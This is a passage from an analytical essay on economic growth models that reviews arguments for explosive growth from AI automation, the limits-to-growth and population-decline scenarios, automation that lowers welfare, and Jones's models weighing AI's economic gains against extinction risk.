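Poor substitution slows a growth explosion, but whether it prevents one depends on how far machines can take over the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes in both runs. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, a figure chosen for illustration, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the middle case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Historical data give no reason to prefer one case over another, because at the past pace all three look the same for the next 75 years.

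The middle case is less reassuring than its slow start suggests. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the whole loop, from ideas to output and back to ideas, by a number Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at

Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, and if Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. At the past pace Φ is 0.95. With n at 1 per cent, the economy that looks like business as usual is on its way to growth of 19 per cent a year. If Φ were 0.9 the figure would be 9 per cent.

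Small changes in σ are enough to move Φ across 1, the threshold for an explosion. Jones and Tonetti's approximation puts Φ at about 0.9 if σ is 0.2, just under 1 if σ is 0.3, and about 1.3 if σ is 0.5. A reader who accepts the rest of the model but thinks σ is 0.5 rather than 0.3 should therefore expect an explosion, though still a slow one.

### Objections to the premises

Jones and Tonetti have two kinds of evidence that σ is low. First, published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks as prices change, so σ between tasks should be lower still. Second, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose to 4.3 per cent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 per cent, even as computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have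 spent a growing share of their budgets on it.

This is good evidence about computers that needed people to run them, but weaker evidence about machines that could run themselves. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts a low σ but argues that it stops mattering once no weak link is human, because every link in a chain made entirely of machines, including the weakest, is improving quickly. By the time the post appeared in July, the paper it discusses used a σ of 0.2, and the blogger still expected growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

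*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives a reason why all the links might become mechanical. In its model, machines improve with data. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, machines' productivity at the next task to be automated keeps pace with their productivity at tasks they already do, and the economy approaches full automation. On this account, the second premise undermines the third. But the model reaches full automation only in the limit, not by any particular date.

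The main disagreement is therefore about speed. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth requires. The reasons are that AI systems now learn in ways that carry over from one task to another, that the length of tasks they can complete is rising fast, and that what robots still need is mostly ordinary engineering. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show these developments.

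Most of the evidence for rapid progress, however, comes from tasks on a computer, and it is disputed whether that progress will extend to physical work such as wiring a house. Past predictions of rapid automation have a poor record. Jones recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, on higher pay, because reading scans is only one part of the job. A driverless car won a well-known desert race in 2005, but driverless cars are still uncommon. In both cases the last steps took far longer than the first ones suggested, though this doesn't show that machines can't do the work. Economists also disagree about how quickly AI will raise productivity. For the coming decade, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon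 Bunel, after questioning some of his choices of evidence, estimate 0.7.

A different reply is that producers can get rid of a bottleneck without automating it. Streaming, for example, made video shop clerks unnecessary without automating their work at the counter. Jones and Tonetti deal with such cases by defining tasks broadly. Tilling the soil is the same task whether farmers do it by hand, with an ox and plough or with a satellite-guided tractor. In the model, a new procedure makes machines or people more productive at an existing task, so the rest of the model can stay the same.

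This answer is consistent, but the more broadly tasks are defined, the more ways there are to do them, and the harder it is to maintain that any task will always need people. Rewiring an old building seems to require an electrician, but providing a building with power might not if machines can put up a new one cheaply. Redesigning a task doesn't remove the need for people when customers want a human, such as a nurse or a footballer. Such tasks may limit growth in total consumption, but they would do little to slow growth in the production of machines, energy and weapons.

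### Feedback loops in AI research

Growth might also begin to accelerate inside one industry, if AI that does AI research can outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) model technology as a network of fields whose advances speed up one another. Suppose a 1 per cent advance in either software or hardware raises the flow of new ideas by 0.6 per cent in the same field and by 0.5 per cent in the other. Neither field can accelerate alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both advance by 1 per cent, the flow of ideas in each rises by 1.1 per cent, so growth speeds up. The general condition for growth to accelerate is that these percentages, arranged in a matrix, have a largest eigenvalue above 1. This eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the feedback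 loops among the fields.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites this paper as showing that a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough. That reading is generous, because Davidson and his co-authors set bottlenecks aside to study diminishing returns. Their result shows when a feedback loop would be strong enough to produce a singularity if there were no bottlenecks.

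Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to put numbers on the loop. Their test is whether AI progress would speed up with no growth in human researchers or computing power. It would if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI

They estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so has the effort that goes into improving them, which gives a return of 1. They express the other two quantities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of AI capability that combines many benchmarks. Making algorithms e times (about 2.7 times) as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score. The product of the three quantities therefore exceeds 1 if each extra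 point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

The best available estimate is that each extra point in a model's score makes engineers 9 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was hard to detect. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which is 9 per cent a point, compounded. The gain over those 16 points would have to be roughly tenfold to meet the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but is getting stronger.

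The fourfold figure is probably too high, so correcting it would strengthen the conclusion. The estimated return to research could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With that figure and no other change, the return would be about 2 and the threshold about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they estimate. If research effort has lately grown much faster than threefold, the threshold rises instead. The calculation is useful for organising the argument, but better data could reverse its conclusion.

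AI research has weak links too. If training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by only about half. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, models need data, and some improvements to algorithms help only in very large training runs. Any of these constraints could cut an acceleration short. A richer AI industry could buy more chips and data, which would strengthen the feedback loop, but that takes longer than rewriting code.

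Even a lasting acceleration might be limited to some kinds of work. AI could become far better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result in minutes, but improve much less at work whose results are slow or hard to judge. By the weak-link formula, gains in software might add only 2 per cent to the economy as a whole, given software's present share.

Cunningham and colleagues collect measures published by the laboratories. All of those below are self-reported by companies that sell the systems in question.

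| Laboratory | What it measures | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimate of their productivity gain from AI, in April 2026 | About fourfold |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About an eightfold rise |
| Anthropic | How often AI made better research decisions than human researchers | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models of 2025 |
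| OpenAI | Share of research computing power used for AI coding, over six months to July 2026 | A hundredfold rise |

The trend is upward, but none of these figures measures discoveries, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. A share can also rise a hundredfold only if it started at 1 per cent or less. Independent studies have reported lower figures. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers put their gain at between 1.4 and 2 times, again by their own estimate. A controlled study of experienced programmers using early-2025 tools found that AI slowed them down.

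### Looking for a singularity in the national accounts

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) checked ordinary economic statistics for signs of an approaching growth explosion. Rapid progress in computing can become the main driver of an economy's growth only if information substitutes well for other goods and inputs. In that case, people should spend a growing share of their income on information goods as these get cheaper. In production, capital should earn a rising share of income, computers should make up a rising share of capital, and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus found that most of these signs were missing, and that the rest were changing so slowly that, on past trends, a singularity was about a century away.

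The later figures are mixed. Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023, as the hypothesis predicts. But computers' share of income has fallen, which counts against the hypothesis and is more direct evidence, because it bears on how well information substitutes for other inputs. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

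These data are strong evidence that no growth explosion has begun, but much weaker evidence that none is coming. In the middle case of Jones and Tonetti's simulation, capital's share stays near its present level while growth rises towards 19 per cent, so someone watching that share would get no warning. Faster productivity growth would be a warning, but at the past pace it would take decades to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

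### Benefits late, harms early

The harder it is to substitute other inputs for one input, the less an abundance of it adds to output and the more a shortage reduces output. Suppose again that software accounts for 2 per cent of output and σ is 0.5. Unlimited software would raise output by 2 per cent. If nobody could find a way around the loss, losing 90 per cent of all software would cut output by 15 per cent, and losing 99 per cent would cut it by two-thirds.

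Jones infers that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harms forward. Large gains come only once machines can do nearly everything, whereas a machine needs to be good at only one thing to do great damage. Jones's example is an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering, which a malicious user could use to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. People can repair a payment system, so an attack on it would most likely cause a deep recession, while a released virus could cause mass deaths, which cannot be reversed. The argument does not establish how probable such attacks are. But if growth follows the slower of his simulated paths, incomes in 2060 will be only about 15 per cent above their old trend, and people may have to live with the worst risks of AI for decades before it makes them much richer.

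## Growth collapse

The models also describe three ways growth could end: fewer and fewer people look for new ideas, resource depletion or environmental damage stops it, or automation itself reduces output or knowledge. Each conclusion depends on different assumptions, and none of these outcomes would necessarily kill anyone.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

To keep a population constant, women need to have slightly more than two children on average. According to the United Nations figures in Jones (2022), *The End of Economic Growth?*, the average had fallen to 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain by 2019, and most of these rates have dropped further since. World population is usually expected to level off at eight to ten billion. Jones asks what would happen to economic growth if the population kept shrinking instead.

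He starts from the idea equation of semi-endogenous growth theory, in which everyone finds ideas while working. Write β for 1 − φ, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Let population fall at rate η, let g be the growth rate of knowledge today, and measure knowledge so that A = 1 today. Then

dA/dt = g e^(−ληt) A^(1−β)

Collecting the terms in A gives A^(β−1) dA = g e^(−ληt) dt. Adding up both sides from today to date t,

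(A^β − 1) / β = g (1 − e^(−ληt)) / (λη)

and solving for A,

A = [1 + (βg/(λη)) (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

The exponential term vanishes in the long run, so knowledge levels off at

(1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

times its present level. With β = 3, λ = 1 and both g and η at 1 per cent, this is the cube root of 4, or 1.59. Knowledge, and with it income per person, ends only 59 per cent higher than today.

In this model, a shrinking population cannot keep getting richer, though a small one can if its size stays constant. A population shrinking by 1 per cent a year does only as much research in all of future time as today's population would do in 100 years, so it ends up with the knowledge that a constant population would have after a century. The constant population would keep adding to its knowledge after that, ever more slowly but without limit.

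| Year | Population, starting from 8 billion | Knowledge | Growth of knowledge | Knowledge if population stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 4.9 billion | 1.30 | 0.28% | 1.36 |
| 100 | 2.9 billion | 1.43 | 0.13% | 1.59 |
| 200 | 1.1 billion | 1.53 | 0.04% | 1.91 |
| 500 | 54 million | 1.58 | 0.002% | 2.52 |

With other plausible parameter values, knowledge still stagnates, but at a different level. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2, it levels off about 90 per cent above its present level. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, it would level off at 2.7 times its present level. Jones also reports that knowledge covers half the distance to its final level in 85 to 133 years, but his formula gives those figures for a population that shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, it gives 49 to 73 years. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial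 Intelligence*, mistakes Jones's half-lives for the time until growth stops, but growth in the model never quite reaches zero.

Capital wears out by 3 to 5 per cent a year, much faster than population is likely to fall, so capital per person would not keep rising even though survivors inherit other people's machines and buildings. Incomes could also fall instead of stagnating if knowledge were lost. Jones assumes that people never lose an idea, but the Tasmanians lost technologies during their thousands of years of isolation. If a thousandth of all knowledge disappeared every year, incomes in a vanishing population would eventually halve about every 700 years.

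Jones does not present this as a forecast, and fertility may recover. Governments would have good reason to encourage it, because a child may grow up to find ideas that benefit everyone, while the parents receive almost none of that benefit. People therefore have fewer children than would be best for society. In a version of the model where people choose how many children to have, a government that corrects this early enough can bring back growth in both population and income. If it waits too long, knowledge is already so large relative to the number of people that one more person adds very little to growth, so even the best policy lets the population keep shrinking. This is the result in Jones's main example, where the curvature of utility, θ, is 1. With θ at 1.5 and his other baseline figures, the best policy leads to decline however early it starts.

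Fertility might also recover without any policy. Some groups have many children, such as Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. Suppose that 1 per cent of humanity belonged to groups growing by 2 per cent a year while everyone else declined by 1 per cent. Those groups would be the majority after about 150 years, and world population would be rising again. This would happen only if their children stayed in the group and had large families too, which is far from certain over six generations. But the empty planet requires low fertility to last everywhere for many centuries, and that is at least as strong an assumption.

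A further reply is that many people who could do research have never had the chance. The blog post *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, from For Our Posterity, highlights Jones's discussion of the talent the world missed while China and India were poor and barriers kept women from inventing. Giving such people the chance would help, but only once. If the world tripled its research effort overnight and population then shrank as before, knowledge would level off at 2.2 times its present level instead of 1.6.

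Machines that do research could remove the problem. For knowledge to keep growing by 1 per cent a year with β at 3, research effort must grow by 3 per cent a year. If population falls by 1 per cent a year, machines must raise research effort per person by about 4 per cent a year, doubling it roughly every 17 years. Computing power has grown faster than that in the past, but such growth would be enough only if machines could do all of the research. If a few steps still needed people, those steps would limit research as the population shrank.

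### Running out of resources

In 1972 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome. The group had built a computer model, World3, to simulate the world from 1900 to 2100. The book's chapter *The Nature of Exponential Growth* explains that anything growing exponentially is part of a positive feedback loop, as when higher wages raise prices and higher prices raise wages.

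World3 has five connected parts: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) identifies the two positive feedback loops that drive it. More people have more children, who have children of their own 15 to 30 years later. More industrial capital produces more output, part of which firms invest in still more capital. Both loops run into limits, such as the amount of farmland and the stock of minerals and fuels. As the richest deposits run out, extraction takes up more capital and leaves less output to invest. Once investment no longer replaces the capital that wears out, industry shrinks, and farming shrinks too because it depends on industrial supplies. Population keeps growing for a while because of delays in the model, overshoots what the smaller economy can support, and then falls.

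The group ran the model under twelve sets of assumptions. In the standard run, a shortage of resources causes the collapse. With twice the resources, pollution causes it instead. Very optimistic assumptions about technology postpone the decline until late in the century. Stopping the growth of either population or capital alone does not prevent a collapse. Stopping both avoids the overshoot only temporarily, because resources still run short and industrial output then falls. A lasting balance also requires policies to save resources and cut pollution. The group insisted that these runs were scenarios, not predictions.

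Nordhaus attacked this kind of modelling in 1973 and returned to it when the group published an update two decades later. In that update's main run, food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 per cent over the next thirty years, while industrial output per person peaks around 2010 and falls to 5 per cent of its peak by 2100. In fact, the world's food supply per person has risen since 1994. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, objects that the group invented its equations instead of estimating them from data, that it allowed no substitution of plentiful inputs for scarce ones, and that it ruled out continuing technological progress. He shows that, without such progress, any one of four conditions is enough to bring growth to an end:

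| What the economy cannot replace | Long-run result without technological progress |
|---|---|
| A natural resource that is running out | Output falls as fast as use of the resource |
| Land for growing food | Output stops growing, so income per person falls as fast as population rises |
| A natural resource, in a world where population rises and falls with income | Incomes stay at subsistence and population shrinks towards extinction |
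| The environment's capacity to absorb a pollutant | Output cannot pass a fixed ceiling |

This explains why twice the resources made so little difference in World3. A larger stock delays the shortage but leaves the condition in place.

Nordhaus then reverses the result by changing two assumptions. He sets the elasticity of substitution between inputs at 1 and adds steady technological progress. Labour earns 60 per cent of income, capital 20 per cent, and land and natural resources 10 per cent each. Population grows by 1 per cent a year, land is fixed, and use of natural resources falls by 0.5 per cent a year. Land and resources together have a weight of 0.2 and do not grow with population, which holds back income per person. The shrinking use of resources holds it back a little more. Income per person therefore rises if technology improves by more than

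0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

In rich countries, technology has improved by 1 to 2 per cent a year, several times the rate needed. Nordhaus also adds up separate estimates of how much energy, minerals, land, climate change and local pollution slow growth. Together, these factors reduce the growth of world output between 1980 and 2050 by an estimated 0.31 percentage points a year, from 2.6 per cent to 2.29. Half of this reduction comes from more expensive energy.

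Nordhaus concedes that if an essential input has no good substitute and technology does not make it go further, even perfect markets cannot prevent decline, because higher prices reflect a shortage without ending it. Whether the world is in that position is a question of fact. As an example of the pollution condition, he calculated that if a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air were catastrophic, the world could safely emit about 7.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year in the long run, a quarter more than it did then. Emissions from fossil fuels now exceed 10 billion tonnes. The economy produces much more output per tonne than it did, as he expected, but the improvement has been too slow to keep emissions below that limit.

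Nordhaus's estimate of the drag includes a climate change loss of only 2 per cent of world output in 2050, and it leaves out plagues and the loss of tropical forests. The economist Steve Keen, in MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020), argues that Nordhaus's climate research falls short of the standard of evidence he had demanded in 1973. The dispute matters because adding up small average losses reveals little about a threshold that the economy might cross.

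Several researchers have since compared World3 with what happened. Graham Turner found in 2008 and again in 2012 that the standard run fitted best. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Herrington found that the double-resources and optimistic-technology runs fitted best. Growth halts in both within about a decade, but only the double-resources run ends in collapse. Nebel and colleagues adjusted 35 of the model's parameters to bring it closer to the data. Their version still collapses, but its peaks are higher and come a few years later. Its overall error is 18 per cent smaller than the standard run's, but it fits food and resources slightly worse, and its error for human welfare is twice as large.

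These comparisons are weaker evidence for a collapse than they sound, because all the scenarios have so far been in their growth phase. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst 2020), Herrington's master's thesis on the same comparison, found that all four scenarios it tested fitted the data closely and that they diverge on several variables only after 2020. A good fit to decades of growth therefore does not show that the model is right about what ends it. Some of the best-fitting runs start to decline within the next ten years, so data from that decade will be a much better test than the last fifty years of data.

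Some limits to growth exist. Naudé cites a calculation that if energy use kept growing by 2.3 per cent a year, waste heat alone would boil the surface of the Earth in about 400 years. But a limit on energy use only stops energy use from growing. World3 produces a collapse only if it also assumes long delays, inputs that nothing can replace, and technology that does not keep improving.

### Automation that undermines itself

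In some models, automation causes an economy to decline even though it raises productivity. In most of these models, this happens because the gains go to people who do not invest them.

Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, ask whether smart machines could put people out of good work and so leave them unable to buy what the machines produce. They find that, under the right conditions, everyone can end up worse off. In a simplified example, each generation works when young, saves a fifth of its wages and lives off its savings when old. Those savings are the next generation's capital. Output is 150 and wages are two-thirds of it, or 100, so saving is 20, just enough to maintain the capital stock. A new machine then raises output by 10 per cent to 165 but cuts the wage share to a half. Wages fall to 82.5 and saving to 16.5. With less capital, the next generation produces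 only about 150 and the one after that about 143. Output eventually settles at 136, lower than before the invention.

A better machine that raised output by a third, to 200, would not have reduced wages and saving, because half of 200 would still have been 100. Similarly, in some versions of the model in *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), small improvements in robots make people worse off and large ones make them better off.

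Sachs and colleagues find that robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when people save little, when workers rely heavily on traditional equipment that loses investment to robots, and when consumers readily switch from goods that need human labor to goods that do not. The last condition is the opposite of a weak link. Consumers who will not accept a substitute for human work limit growth, but they also protect wages.

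The result depends on who saves. If the owners in the example also saved a fifth of their income, total saving after the invention would be 33 instead of 16.5, and capital would grow. But in these models the owners are mostly old people who spend what they have. Sachs and colleagues point out that taxing them to fund transfers to the young could therefore make every generation better off. Benzell and his co-authors add that cruder measures, such as weakening intellectual property rights or restricting the supply of labour, could make things worse.

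A related argument is that growth could collapse for lack of demand. Naudé, who would like economists to study the possibility of an AI-induced growth collapse, cites models of this, including one he wrote with Thomas Gries. In these models, AI replaces almost all human labour in production, wages disappear, and firms can no longer sell what they make. But every sale still generates income, and if workers don't receive it, the owners of the machines do. Demand falls short only if the owners neither spend nor invest that income. That could cause a long slump, though it would be unlikely to be permanent if governments were willing to tax the owners or give people money to spend.

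The newest models concern knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines one in which people who work something out for themselves also add to what everyone knows. For example, a programmer solves a problem and posts the solution online. She does all the work but gets only part of the benefit, so even without AI, people put in too little effort. When AI gives her the answer directly, she makes less effort, fewer solutions appear online, and the common stock of knowledge decays. AI draws on that same stock, so its answers get worse too.

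As *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* stresses, knowledge collapses in this model only if people cut their effort sharply when AI meets their immediate needs. When AI's answers become unreliable, people also have more reason to work things out for themselves again, which counteracts the loss of knowledge. This effect fails if they do not notice that the answers have become worse, or if so much knowledge has been lost that learning has become harder.

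Other recent work raises similar concerns. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) mentions Peterson's argument that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge. It also mentions a model by Baumann and colleagues in which people choose between their own effort and an AI that becomes less beneficial as more people use it. In that model, welfare can fall below its pre-AI level. AI systems that learn from other AI systems' output may make the problem worse, because each round of copying tends to lose some of the variety in the original.

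Lower welfare or narrower knowledge is less severe than a growth collapse. More importantly, these models assume that new knowledge comes only from people, while the models of a growth explosion assume that machines can produce it. Both assumptions could be true at different times, because AI might become good enough to discourage people from learning before it can make discoveries without them. The damage done in the interval would depend on how long it lasted and how much of the lost knowledge people or machines could recover.

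### Is permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe?

Suppose that growth stops for good, but nobody dies early and eight billion people go on living as well as people do today. Naudé quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which counts a risk as existential if it would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. This stagnation would be permanent, but whether it would be drastic depends on how much better life could have become.

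The earlier worked example on recession, stagnation and extinction gave a figure for this with ρ at 1 per cent. At a lower ρ, permanent stagnation costs a larger share of total future welfare:

| Pure time preference, ρ | Loss at θ = 1 | Loss at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 25% | 10% |
| 0.1 per cent | 77% | 14% |

At θ = 2, the loss cannot exceed one-seventh, however small ρ is, because present utility is 6 and the ceiling is 7. People in rich countries would already have most of what consumption can give them, so stagnation would be disappointing but not drastic. At θ = 1, utility has no ceiling, so the loss approaches 100 per cent as ρ approaches zero, and stagnation would be drastic. People who accept Bostrom's definition can therefore still disagree about whether stagnation is an existential catastrophe, because they disagree about the curvature of utility. Under the narrower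 definition used by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, it is not one at either value of θ, because eight billion people would still have good lives. This leaves aside the danger that a society without new technology might remain exposed to the risks it already has.

Jones's empty planet differs because its population disappears as well. At a decline of 1 per cent a year, a population of eight billion falls to a million after about 900 years, and the last person dies after about 2,300. The economist Sam Kortum (2022), discussing *The End of Economic Growth?*, was "not sure I care if they're only 2.7 times richer than us". His reaction is reasonable, because if the decline continues to the end, humanity goes extinct, which is an existential catastrophe under every definition, whatever income the last people have. But each generation before then could reverse the decline by having more children, and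 about ninety generations in a row would have to fail to do so.

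## How much existential risk faster growth could justify

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when it would be right to keep developing an AI that could make everyone much richer but might also kill everyone, and when it would be right to stop. He assumes that an AI able to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity.

### Switching the AI on and off

In the simpler of the two models in the 2023 working paper, Jones supposes that society runs an advanced AI for T years and then switches it off for good. While it runs, consumption grows at rate g and the hazard rate is h. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year. With today's consumption set to 1, expected welfare is proportional to

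e^(−hT) u(c), where c = e^(gT)

Another year of AI destroys a fraction h of this welfare and raises consumption by a fraction g. The loss and the gain are equal when

v(c) = g/h

where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, about 6 for Americans today. Population and time preference drop out of the rule because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

Suppose the AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and a hazard rate of 1 per cent. Another year of it raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of losing something worth six times consumption, a cost of 6 per cent. Society should therefore switch it on. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and once it is worth ten years' consumption they should switch the AI off. The stopping point depends on the curvature of utility, θ:

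| θ | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With log utility, it is right to accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. By comparison, American output per person has grown only about 18-fold since 1870. But if the hazard rate is 2 per cent, the loss from another year of AI is 12 per cent and the gain is 10 per cent, so society should never switch it on at any of these values of θ. At 1.5 per cent, with log utility, society should run AI for less than seven years. Jones calls his hazard rates "completely made up". *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), describes the exercise as back-of-the-envelope maths, so the rule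 for stopping is more useful than the numbers in the table.

### The ceiling on utility

Present utility is 6. With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds 0.69. When θ = 2, utility cannot exceed 7, and the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125.

Now compare today's consumption, held constant for ever, with a gamble that brings infinite consumption but kills everyone with probability p. At θ = 2 the gamble is worth taking if

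(1 − p) × 7 > 6

which means that p must be below 1/7, or about 14 per cent. With log utility there is no ceiling, so infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain death. The same calculation works for finite gains:

| Immediate, permanent rise in consumption | Acceptable risk, log utility | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
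| 1,000 times | 54% | 14% | 7.7% |
| A million times | 70% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Infinite | Anything below 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

The three columns are fairly close for a doubling of consumption but diverge for enormous gains, so the choice of θ matters most in a growth explosion.

Jones's own figure for infinite consumption at θ = 2 is 7.1 per cent, half of one-seventh. In the richer model he uses, society decides once and for all whether to adopt the AI and faces the whole risk at that moment. If it declines, consumption still grows by 2 per cent a year. Jones discounts the future by 2 per cent a year, including 1 point for mortality. At these rates, ordinary growth gives people an average discounted utility of 6.5, halfway from 6 to the ceiling of 7. The AI can therefore add only 0.5, so the highest risk it could justify is 0.5/7, or 7.1 per cent.

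| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Between log utility and θ = 2 the answer changes quickly. Jones's formula gives 17 per cent for infinite consumption at θ = 1.5.

Jones prefers a θ above 1 partly because he finds it unappealing that, with log utility, a singularity would justify any risk short of certain death. Many people will share this judgement about the conclusion, but it isn't evidence of how much people would enjoy being a thousand times richer. The ceiling applies only to what consumption can provide. AI could raise it by making life better in ways that no amount of money can buy today. Raising the ceiling from 7 to 8 would increase the acceptable risk, compared with constant consumption,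 from one in seven to one in four.

### Longer lives

In the last two columns of his table, Jones assumes that AI also cuts mortality from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At θ = 2, this raises the acceptable risk for an AI that brings 10 per cent growth from 4.9 to 29 per cent.

The utility function caps the value of extra consumption but not the value of extra years of life. Halving mortality lowers the total discount rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent a year, which makes a constant stream of utility worth 67 times one year's utility instead of 50 times. This gain of one-third justifies a 25 per cent risk of losing everything, since three-quarters of 67 is about 50. Longer lives therefore account for most of the 29 per cent, and faster growth adds only a few percentage points. Someone who cares only about surviving could accept this gamble,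 because it exchanges one risk of death for another.

The 29 per cent figure assumes that medicine would make no progress without the AI. If ordinary research would have cut mortality by a quarter anyway, the acceptable risk falls to about 18 per cent. It would fall further if a narrower and safer AI could find most of the cures. Jones's result gives a strong reason to value medical progress, but it supports building a dangerous general AI only if there is no safer way to get the same benefit.

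### Russian roulette with new ideas

Jones had already worked out why richer people should take fewer risks. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) deals with dangerous technologies in general, from nuclear accidents to engineered viruses. In its "Russian roulette" model, each generation chooses whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction g, but with probability π it kills that generation. In the 2013 draft of *Life and Growth*, the approximate condition for continuing is

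g > v(c) × π/(1 − π)

When θ is 1 or more, v(c) rises with consumption, so a society that keeps avoiding disaster will eventually want to stop taking the risk. Suppose that each round takes a year, raises consumption by 2 per cent and has a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster. At θ = 2, people should stop after about 55 years, when they are three times as rich as Americans are today. With log utility (θ = 1), they should continue for about 700 years, until they are roughly a million times as rich.

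Jones's fuller model also includes research that saves lives. The result there depends on θ and on β, the percentage by which deaths fall when life-saving goods per person rise by 1 per cent. If θ is above 1 + β, the value of each life rises faster than the number of preventable deaths falls, so people should move an ever larger share of research and work into safety. Consumption then keeps growing, but more slowly than it could. With θ at 2, β at 0.25, Jones's figure of 3 for how quickly ideas get harder to find, and his other parameters at 1, it grows at 57 per cent of the feasible rate. Total output does not slow in the long run, because it includes life-saving goods.

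Growth stops altogether in the roulette model because growth itself creates the danger, and no amount of safety spending can reduce it. AI resembles this case if each more capable system is a new gamble, but the fuller model is the better guide if safety research can keep making those systems less dangerous.

Jones's evidence mostly favours the case in which safety slows consumption. From 1960 to 2007, American death rates fell by 1.2 per cent a year while health spending rose by 4.1 per cent a year. This puts β at about 0.3, even if health spending caused the entire decline, and the threshold for θ at about 1.3. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7 per cent in 1960 to about 25 per cent in 2007, as the model predicts, though Jones concedes that research may have followed health spending that grew for other reasons.

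Direct estimates of θ differ widely. Studies of asset prices and labour supply commonly find values above 1.5, while some studies of how people spread their spending over time imply values below 1. Two studies that track the value of life over time find that it rises about twice as fast as income, which fits a θ of about 2, but a review of many separate studies finds that it rises more slowly than income, which fits a θ below 1. A value near 2 is a reasonable central choice, but nobody has observed how people value consumption at a thousand times present levels, where the choice of θ matters most.

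### From abundance to extinction

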